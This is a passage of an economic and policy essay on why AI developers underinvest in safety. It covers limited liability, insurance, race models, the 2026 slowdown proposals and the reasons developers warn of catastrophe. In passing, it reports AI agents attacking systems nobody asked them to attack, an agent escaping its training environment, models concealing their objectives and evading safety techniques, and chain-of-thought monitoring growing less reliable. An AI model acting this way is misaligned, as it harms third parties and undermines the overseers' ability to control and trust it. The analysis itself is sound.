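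A company is judgment-proof when it lacks the assets to pay for the harm it causes, which is one form of the underdeterrence that Wiener describes. The economist Steven Shavell showed that such companies ignore any liability beyond their assets, and *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies this result to AI start-ups selling legal help. Liability may also be limited because victims would have to prove that the company caused the harm. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that other rules have to accompany the law of damages because it acts after the harm.

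The example considers only money. Executives can also go to prison or lose their reputations, and in an AI catastrophe they could die with everyone else. These are real reasons for care, but they affect the people who run the company much more than its finances.

How much the cap matters depends on the size of the disaster. Cristian Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, asked in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) whether AI developers could pay $20 billion in damages, which he takes to be roughly the most that commercial insurance could cover. He found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, while many start-ups could not. To his surprise, he concluded that limited assets were less of a problem for the industry than the race for market share and the way safety research benefits competitors.

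Trout's figures date from mid-2025. Based on late-2026 figures, Anthropic could pay $20 billion too. So a large company has strong financial reasons to avoid an ordinary industrial disaster, and those reasons grow with its value. At a valuation of $2 trillion, Anthropic's owners would bear up to 4 percent of a $50 trillion loss instead of 1 percent, but no company is nearly large enough to bear most of it.

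### Insurers and investors

Insurance could narrow the gap. An insurer that had to pay for a disaster would charge dangerous companies more, or refuse to cover them until they improved. It might also pay for safety work that no single company would fund. LawAI, a think tank on AI and law, compares this with fire insurance. Making one house fire-resistant also protects its neighbours, and an insurer that covers the whole street gains from that added protection, while the homeowner doesn't.

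With AI, however, insurers have mostly pulled back from coverage. By April 2026, US state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from business policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million in coverage for emerging AI risks, far less than the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a single copyright settlement. Insurers stay solvent by covering many customers whose losses are unrelated, but if thousands of businesses use the same model, one fault could produce thousands of claims at once.

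Anthropic likewise warned investors in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. According to Trout, US property and casualty insurers had a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion, so the losses from a $50 trillion disaster would be about 45 times as large. Insurance therefore can't remove the gap in the example, although insurers who covered the first $20 billion might insist on precautions that also made larger disasters less likely.

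Shareholders bought despite the prospectus's warnings. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the risk section at 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's. The section included a warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The limited-liability example offers one explanation for the demand. A shareholder who pays $83 for a share can lose at most $83, whether the company goes bankrupt over a bad contract or destroys a continent, so the extra harm doesn't affect what the share is worth. But investors may also have disbelieved the warning, or reasoned that the risk would be the same whether they bought or not. The share price alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

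Companies can choose a legal form that gives their owners' financial interests less priority. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust of financially disinterested people who can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. However, the founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on other matters, and Mowshowitz reads the rules as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust. The structure permits the company to give up profit for safety but does not specify how much it will give up.

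### What customers will pay for

Profit also funds safety work, since a company without revenue can't hire researchers or buy the computing power they need. Leigh points out that economic growth has made people safer from natural catastrophes, because richer societies can afford the astronomers who find asteroids. Anthropic's third-quarter costs included $2 billion for matching its employees' donations to charity, though how much of that will go to AI safety is unknown. Some safety work earns back its cost, because a model that invents facts or deletes files loses customers.

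Trout distinguishes accidents that hurt a product's buyers from accidents that hurt everyone else. Buyers can go elsewhere after a bad experience, but a bystander who dies in an AI-assisted attack was never a customer. Trout therefore expects markets to prevent ordinary product faults reasonably well but catastrophes poorly.

Contracts are some of the better evidence for this. CSIS found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google protect business customers against copyright claims. That protection doesn't cover wrongful death, AI-driven cyberattacks or harm from a system acting on its own. For those harms, OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a customer to the previous 12 months of fees, and other developers offer similar terms. So customers have won protection against a familiar kind of lawsuit they could face, and have generally accepted the limits on other claims because there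 are only a handful of suppliers.

A survey that CSIS also cites found that more than two-thirds of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries would pay at least 10 percent more in premiums for cover against generative AI risks. This shows that businesses care about their own losses. It is weaker evidence that they would pay for safer models, since insurance compensates the buyer without making the model safer.

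Developers also have their own reasons to keep models under control. Anthropic's models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research. The company warned investors in its prospectus that misbehaving models could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in future systems. This is probably the best commercial case for alignment research, and it covers some of the same failures that could lead to an AI catastrophe. But the incentive is limited, because a fault that neither the developer nor the customer can detect doesn't reduce sales until it causes harm. Anthropic also said in the prospectus that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives.

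Other precautions cost money. Anthropic told investors that delaying, restricting or cancelling a release for more testing could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Restricting how a product is used can also be expensive. Anthropic lost US government business because it refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic warned that the dispute could lead other customers to delay buying or to stop. The case is unusual because the customer was the government, and a federal district court found the government's actions retaliatory before an appeals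 court upheld the label.

Who would suffer without a precaution is a fairly good guide to whether it pays:

| Safety work | Who suffers without it | Commercial reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer errors in everyday use | Customers | Strong |
| Protection from copyright claims | Customers | Strong enough for developers to put it in contracts |
| Keeping models from sabotaging the developer's own work | The developer, then possibly everyone | Real, for faults that it can detect |
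| Blocking help with weapons or cyberattacks | Mostly outsiders | Weak, mainly through lawsuits and reputation |
| Safety research that rivals can copy | Everyone | Weak |
| Delaying a release for more testing | Mostly outsiders | Often negative |

Reputation is the least predictable of these rewards. An accident at one developer could turn the public against all of them, as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 turned the American public against nuclear power. Trout treats this as a shared problem for the industry. All developers would gain if none had such an accident, but each bears only part of the damage from its own. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic's prospectus raised the possibility of a serious incident involving another company's AI. This shared risk gives a careful company a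 reason to want its rivals to be careful too, and to support rules that bind all of them.

### Tobacco, fossil fuels and nuclear power

Tobacco and fossil fuels were profitable hazards before AI. Studies in 1950 linked smoking to lung cancer, and in 1954 US cigarette makers took out newspaper advertisements disputing the evidence. The largest companies began settling with states over the costs of smoking only in 1997. After separate deals with four states, they agreed in 1998 to pay the other 46 at least $206 billion over 25 years. Oil companies acted similarly. Exxon's scientists told its managers in the late 1970s that burning fossil fuels would warm the planet, and the company later helped fund groups that cast doubt on this.

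In the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, the people who knew most about the danger also earned the most from it, and the profits paid for resistance as well as research. But tobacco and fossil fuels do their damage gradually. Researchers could count cases of lung cancer for decades, and the cigarette companies still existed to pay when the states sued, though they passed much of the bill on to smokers through higher prices. An AI catastrophe might leave no such interval between the evidence and the harm. AI also resembles fossil fuels more than tobacco in who gets hurt, because most victims of a warmer climate or an AI catastrophe would have had no say in the companies' decisions.

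AI differs from tobacco and oil in ways that could help prevent harm. Its makers warn publicly about its dangers, while tobacco and oil companies spent years denying the dangers of their own products. AI executives would be exposed to a global disaster themselves, whereas cigarette executives could choose not to smoke. Unlike cigarettes, AI can also help defend against the harms it creates, for example by finding software flaws before attackers do.

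Nuclear power may be the nearest comparison, since it combines a commercial product with a small chance of a sudden disaster. Private insurers would not cover commercial reactors at any price the utilities could pay. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which put the government behind the industry's largest liabilities, and later Congresses have kept renewing it. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare something similar for AI, but notes that the nuclear law covers only about a hundred reactors at known sites under a single regulator. A free guarantee would make the skew worse, because companies that expect the government to pay for the largest losses have even less reason to prevent them. Trout suggests charging companies premiums based on the risk they create, which would work like a tax on dangerous capability.

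## How races between companies and between states affect safety

In the previous section's examples, companies chose their projects as if nobody else were building AI. When a company has rivals, a month of extra testing also gives them a month to catch up. If races work as economists expect, developers will take fewer precautions as their rivals get closer, and even those who want to slow down will wait for an agreement that binds the others. A leading developer that held back for a long time while its rivals carried on would be evidence against this.

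### Total effort, best effort and weakest effort

How much free-riding damages a public good depends on how contributions combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed this out in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), and Scott Barrett applied it to global problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Suppose five companies put 2, 3, 5, 5 and 6 units of effort into safety. Everyone's level of safety is 21 if it depends on total effort, 6 if it depends on the best single effort, and 2 if it depends on the weakest.

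Limiting climate change, the standard case of free-riding, depends on total effort, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. Deflecting an asteroid depends on the best single effort, because one successful mission protects everyone and a second adds nothing. A country that would gain more than the mission costs therefore has reason to pay for it alone. The mission does not happen if no single country would gain enough, or if several wait for each other.

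To illustrate protection that depends on the weakest effort, Hirshleifer imagined a low island where each family maintains a stretch of the sea wall and the sea comes in at the lowest point. Nobody can free-ride, because a family that neglects its stretch floods its own land, but nobody has a reason to build higher than the lowest neighbour. Barrett's example is smallpox eradication, which had to succeed in every country. Glenn Harrison and Hirshleifer later had volunteers play these games for money and found much more free-riding when the best effort counted than when the weakest did.

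AI safety has parts that resemble each case:

| What counts | Parts of AI safety | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Finding and fixing software flaws before attackers do, slowing the overall pace of AI progress | Heavy free-riding |
| Best single effort | Alignment and interpretability methods that anyone can copy | One rich company may pay for all, though less than would be best for everyone |
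| Weakest effort | Keeping dangerous models from escaping, being stolen or helping to make weapons | Everyone matches the least careful developer, unless others help or force it to improve |

The line between problems that depend on the best effort and those that depend on the weakest is blurry. Discovering a way to detect misbehaving models depends on the best effort, but the published method protects nobody until developers use it, and adoption depends on the weakest effort. The classification also depends on how well good AI can defend against bad AI. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) calls the need for defensive systems the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly. If one careful company's models could contain everyone else's mistakes, safety would depend largely on the best effort, and that company would have a good reason to stay ahead.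 Otherwise, its lead would do little to protect anyone from a careless rival.

The sea wall is a hopeful comparison because nobody on the island gains from a low wall, except by saving money on construction. Rich countries could help poor ones fight smallpox because the poor ones also wanted to be rid of it. A careless AI developer usually isn't short of money, and its carelessness may put it ahead, which is the difference that race models start from.

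### Racing to the precipice

The standard model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (technical report 2013, journal version 2016). In the model, several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a team that adds safety loses an equal amount of speed. The winner's *s* is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

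A team gets 1 if it wins and avoids disaster, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity. At an enmity of 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

In a race between two teams that know each other's capabilities, one team has a capability of 0.7 and the other 0.5, so the leader is 0.2 ahead. The enmity between them is 0.5. How safe can the leader be without being overtaken?

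| Leader's safety | Follower's result if the leader wins | Follower's result if it overtakes | What the follower does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | just under 0.1 | Lets the leader win |
| 0.4 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | just under 0.2 | Lets the leader win |
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | just under 0.3 | Overtakes |

To overtake, the follower must choose a safety level more than 0.2 below the leader's, which is worth doing only if the leader has chosen more than 0.4. The leader therefore chooses 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. In general, if the leader has a lead of Δ and a safety level of *s*, and the enmity is *e*, the follower overtakes when *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader's safety level is therefore its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman give the same rule for teams with open information.

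In the model, a small lead is dangerous. Two equally capable teams with any enmity at all take no safety precautions, so disaster is certain and both get a payoff of 0. With an enmity of 0.5, each could have expected 0.75 if they had agreed on full safety and had an even chance of winning. Attitudes matter as much as technology. With a lead of 0.2, lowering the enmity from 0.5 to 0.2 would make the leader perfectly safe.

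### More teams and more information

According to the paper's abstract, extra teams can increase the danger, and the danger also grows as teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. The table gives the chance of disaster at an enmity of 0.5, calculated from the model under each of the paper's three assumptions about what teams know. Capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, except in the last column, where the range is 0 to 2 and skill matters more relative to risk-taking.

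| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams | Two teams, skill matters more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 19% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every row, because the top two teams are then usually closer in capability. But if the enmity is only 0.1 and each team knows just its own capability, adding a third team lowers the risk slightly, from 39.4 to 37.5 percent, because the best of three teams tends to be more capable than the best of two, so it can take more precautions and still win.

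The effect of information is also more complicated than the abstract suggests. Having no information is always safest, but whether open information is worse than private information depends on how much skill matters. Open information reassures a team that is far ahead and alarms one that is barely ahead, and either effect can be larger. This complicates proposals that ask AI companies to publish their progress, since outsiders need that information to judge the danger, but rivals could use it to judge how much caution they can take without losing the race.

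In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han and colleagues modeled companies racing over many rounds, where careless ones risked a setback or a penalty. The result depended on how soon a company could win. When dominance was close, companies that ignored safety won at society's expense. In longer races, society gained from more risk-taking under some conditions, and regulation would then have been harmful. If AI timelines are short, AI development resembles the shorter race.

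The 2025 model of strategic preemption is more pessimistic than Armstrong's because the shared disaster cancels out of every competitor's decision. In Armstrong's model, teams restrain themselves because their own carelessness raises the chance of a disaster that would hurt them. That restraint disappears if each company believes that someone else would build the same dangerous system anyway.

In all of these models, safety work only slows development, but some safety work also improves the product. Pachocki's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an AI model on people's judgements of its answers and was key to building early AI assistants. The race models apply best to work that mostly takes time, such as extra testing before a release.

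### What the companies have done

OpenAI and Anthropic were nearly even in late 2026. *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) gives both companies' best models a score of 174 and puts OpenAI's computing commitments at $750 billion, not far below Anthropic's. *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (Reuters, 2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might not have come so quickly without their rivalry, and *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* (Murgia, 2026) traces a race-like dynamic to the split between them.

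In the last two years covered by Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast as in the two years before. A race would produce this pattern, but so would better methods and more computing power, and the speed-up roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models.

The companies' own statements and safety rules are more direct evidence. According to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a critic's post about that model's 2024 launch, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given the donor Dustin Moskovitz the impression that Anthropic would not meaningfully push the frontier forward with a launch. This was never a firm public promise, and by 2026 Anthropic was competing for the lead. In April 2025 OpenAI amended its Preparedness Framework so that it could adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without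 comparable protection. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its equivalent policy and dropped a promise to pause training whenever its safeguards fell short. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that one-sided promises made little sense while competitors pressed ahead.

Both changes fit the race models well, since each company made its own caution depend on its rivals' caution. Pachocki's account of OpenAI's research fits them too. He writes that OpenAI concentrates on automating AI research because this is "the only way to remain at the frontier", but adds that he doesn't mean that greatly accelerating the field is the right collective choice.

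In September 2026 the companies' leaders began asking for a slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI's growing ability to build its successors had made progress much faster since the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. His plan has three steps:

1. Each company lets outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
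2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to the call for a slowdown (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). Gibson (2026) also reported, in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, that the call was gaining support among the heads of the largest companies. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called such agreement rare but noted that other forces were still pushing for speed.

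OpenAI also acted alone in September, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped the closed environment where it was being trained. It later said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". This is the best evidence against the race models, in which a company tied with a rival has no room for caution. But OpenAI's accident gave it reasons to stop that a rival without one doesn't share.

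Anthropic's step was easier to take, because evaluators slow a company down less than a pause does. But competition can limit what evaluators publish. The research organisation METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic removed from the report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but the public has to take much of the reasoning behind them on trust.

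Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) describes how he asked new employees to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He reports that those companies almost always became more interested in a practice after a few recruits had mentioned it. This account comes only from Anthropic's side, and it covers practices that recruits can see and that slow development only a little. Amodei also acknowledges that a leading company can more easily raise other companies' safety standards, but that its lead speeds up the whole field.

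It may be illegal for AI companies to agree to slow down. Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing and other anticompetitive agreements. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint is based on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. Antitrust law normally protects customers from companies that agree to compete less, and a joint slowdown can fairly be described as such an agreement, whatever its motive.

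On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence" that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Such an accord might improve the weakest company's internal checks, but companies can still gain by going faster.

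### Rivalry and talks between states

Governments face the same problem with more enmity and no court above them. Amodei wants the United States to seek safety cooperation with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. In the precipice model, these aims can conflict because export controls may widen the American lead, which allows more safety, but may also increase enmity, which allows less. If the controls doubled both the lead, from 0.1 to 0.2, and the enmity, from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety would stay at 0.25.

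The United States and China have cooperated a little. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline reduces the chance that one side mistakes an accident for an attack, but it doesn't slow development.

International AI summits have moved away from the subject of safety. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement, and US Vice President JD Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI. India called its February 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit.

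The UN General Assembly voted in August 2025 to create a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a yearly dialogue between governments, neither of which has the power to limit anyone. Altman told the Security Council in September 2026 that countries should adopt shared standards for the most advanced AI. OpenAI has gone further and called for an international organisation that could help the world slow development when necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

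These talks involve most of the world's governments, but only a few countries have companies near the frontier. Where safety depends on whichever of those few makes the weakest effort, an agreement between the United States and China would help more than a declaration by a hundred other countries. It would also be much harder to reach, because each would be giving up a possible advantage over its main rival.

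### The proposals on limits

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published a measure of how OpenAI's models, including one unreleased model, had improved since GPT-3.5, and suggested that companies use it to set common limits. That date comes from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site 机器之心 on the exchange that followed. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned the idea into a wider proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

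Altman and Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to promise the same.

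Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word or piece of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, and its perplexity is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right answer a probability of 1/8 would have a loss of 2.08 and a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would set a minimum. Companies might agree, for example, not to go below 6 until they could show that people could still monitor what their models did.

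Pachocki's September essay helps explain why OpenAI chose a measure of pretraining. OpenAI checks its models mainly by reading the reasoning they write before answering. He reported that this was becoming less reliable, partly because better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they write no reasoning. A limit on pretraining would slow one cause of that decline in reliability.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI's proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI argues that shared rules are necessary so that cautious companies don't fall behind. The race models support this argument, but cautious companies could still fall behind unless someone checks compliance and penalizes violations.

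In a reply on 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It misses much of what makes a model capable, and companies could easily game it. It would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well, which loss doesn't register at all.

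Epoch AI's data support Kaplan on the last point, since progress sped up around when companies turned to reinforcement learning. A company at the perplexity floor could keep improving its models through reinforcement learning without breaking the agreement. Computing power is no easier to use as a limit. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than the 10^26 training operations that California's SB 53 uses to define a frontier model.

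Outsiders cannot tell from the two companies' loss curves which one is ahead. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Companies would need a common test before they could agree on a shared limit. The lack of a common measure may also have made it easier for the companies to publish, because neither had to reveal the size of any lead.

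Other proposals measure what companies do rather than how capable their models are. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests publishing how much AI research is automated, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose limiting the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. They expect companies to relabel work to escape the limit, so they would rather count some harmless work as dangerous than miss some dangerous work. Amodei's November outline for US legislation would combine outside testing and embedded evaluators with limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

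The two companies disagree less than they appear to, since both say they want shared limits. But each would benefit from a measure that restricts the other more, and nothing published shows which company a perplexity limit would restrict first. Having an independent body choose the measure would at least remove the suspicion that either company favored it for its own advantage.

### Whether belief creates the race

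Some critics think talk of a race is itself a large part of the problem. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that such talk can encourage corner-cutting even if no race is under way. Han and colleagues make a similar point with the Thomas theorem from sociology, which holds that situations people believe to be real have real consequences. Karpf writes that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, and that regulation shapes which uses of a technology are profitable.

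Whether a credible promise can end a race between companies depends on what a company gains by racing against a careful rival. Suppose two companies each get a benefit of 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race, and a company that slows down alone gets 0. If racing against a careful rival brings 2, each company would prefer to slow down as long as it expected the other to do so. They race only because each expects the other to race, so a credible promise to slow down could end the race. If racing against a careful rival brings 4, each does better by racing whatever the other does, and only enforcement helps.

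In 2023, OpenAI's leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work, because superintelligence gets cheaper to build every year and more groups are able to try. Amodei still thinks that stopping or pausing is infeasible, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. On this view, a change of attitude would not remove the causes of the race.

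That argument is much stronger against a permanent worldwide ban than against slowing frontier development, where the competitors are few and know each other. Both companies now support some form of slowdown. The people who made the argument in 2023 also had a commercial interest in its conclusion, although that doesn't make it wrong.

If mistaken expectations alone caused the race, the leaders' agreement in September should have ended or at least slowed it. Anthropic's published data include unreleased models from August, September and November, and the November model was markedly better than its best public model. But this is a weak test, since three months is a short time and no company could check whether its rivals had slowed down. Anthropic had only begun working with its first embedded evaluators that autumn.

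## Why AI developers warn of catastrophe

Since 2023, many AI developers have warned of catastrophe, whereas cigarette makers and oil companies dismissed warnings about their products and left academics and campaigners to make them. The AI warnings should reduce neglect of the risk, but how much depends on why the developers give them and who believes them.

### Who has warned

The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. Its signatories agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed, including Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award for work behind modern AI, also signed. IT Brew (2023) noted that Yann LeCun, who shared the award with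 them and led AI research at Meta, did not. The nonprofit wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts took the danger seriously. The statement contained no proposed measures and named nobody to carry any out, so companies could sign it without committing to any action.

Later warnings were more specific. In an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described in January, Amodei warned of civilisation-level damage unless people intervened quickly. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI research. Amodei, Pachocki, Kaplan and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed it. The signatories explained that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

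Amodei had not always favoured slowing down. He now writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Elon Musk signed the 2023 call for a six-month pause, and four months later he announced his own AI company.

Some producers still behave in the classic way. After Amodei's September essay, Hassabis called its direction correct, but Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that each company should make sure of its own safety and already had good reason to, including "significant liability". *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said market forces were enough and no new laws were needed. Nvidia sells chips to all the developers, so a slowdown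 would reduce its sales whichever developer was ahead. Meta is the odd case, because Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown two months after his chief scientist signed a request to prepare for one.

### Employees who leave and employees who stay

Employees who resign in protest have less to gain from a warning than their chief executives do. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let former employees keep their shares.

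Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ABC11's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had absorbed it but were racing to be first because they trusted no rival to be as responsible.

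*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two people who still worked at Anthropic then backed parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned, though this is only his impression of his colleagues. If money led people to deny the danger, senior staff should be the least concerned, because they tend to own more shares.

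Resignations are a biased sample, because people who aren't worried leave without announcing it. The surveys of AI researchers that Jones cites, with median answers of 5 or 10 percent, are a better check. Even if their wording is flawed, many of the respondents had no stake in any frontier developer, so commercial motives can't explain all of the worry.

### Five explanations

The simplest explanation is that the leaders mean what they say. If they believe that others will build very powerful AI regardless, they may conclude that the world is safer with a careful company in the lead, because it can study the most capable models and help shape the rules. If this explanation is right, insiders should say the same things in private as in public, and the company should accept burdensome rules as long as they bind its rivals too.

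A company can sincerely believe that joining the race makes the world safer and still be wrong. Suppose a careless developer working alone would have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A more careful company then joins the race, and the competition makes both hurry. The careless developer's risk rises to 26 percent, the careful company's is 18 percent, and each is equally likely to win. The overall risk is now 22 percent, so the careful company has made the world more dangerous by joining. Many of the physicists who built the atomic bomb did so because they feared that Germany would get one first. When that fear turned out to be groundless in late 1944, Joseph Rotblat was almost the only one who left.

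A second possibility is that the leaders want regulation because it would hurt their competitors more than their own companies. A company with thousands of employees can afford audits and licences that would bankrupt a start-up. DuPont, the largest maker of ozone-destroying chemicals, disputed the science for years but backed international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell the substitutes. If this explanation is right, we should expect AI leaders to favour rules that cover small companies and resist rules that apply mainly to their own.

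Others see the warnings as advertising, because a product that could overturn civilisation must be extremely capable, and customers and investors pay for capability. Quartz read Amodei's January essay partly as a positioning statement and counted 12 uses of his phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter". If the warnings are advertising, we would expect developers to exaggerate, time the warnings to launches and share sales, and avoid any precaution that costs revenue.

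Warnings may also protect a company's reputation, especially with its own staff. Good researchers are scarce, and many of them are frightened of AI and prefer an employer who shares their fear. If companies warn for this reason, chief executives' warnings are likely to follow those of their employees, and companies are likely to weaken their promises where neither staff nor the public would notice.

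Finally, a company may warn of catastrophe to spread the blame in advance. After a disaster, its leaders could say that they had told everyone and had asked governments to act. If this is the motive, we would expect them to stress collective responsibility and try to limit their company's liability.

Several of these explanations can be true at once, and a person can sincerely believe something that is also profitable to say. But they imply different things about what the companies should do.

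### Positions on bills

In 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to write safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train and made them liable for catastrophic harm. The threshold would have exempted most start-ups. Anthropic asked for amendments and then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it.

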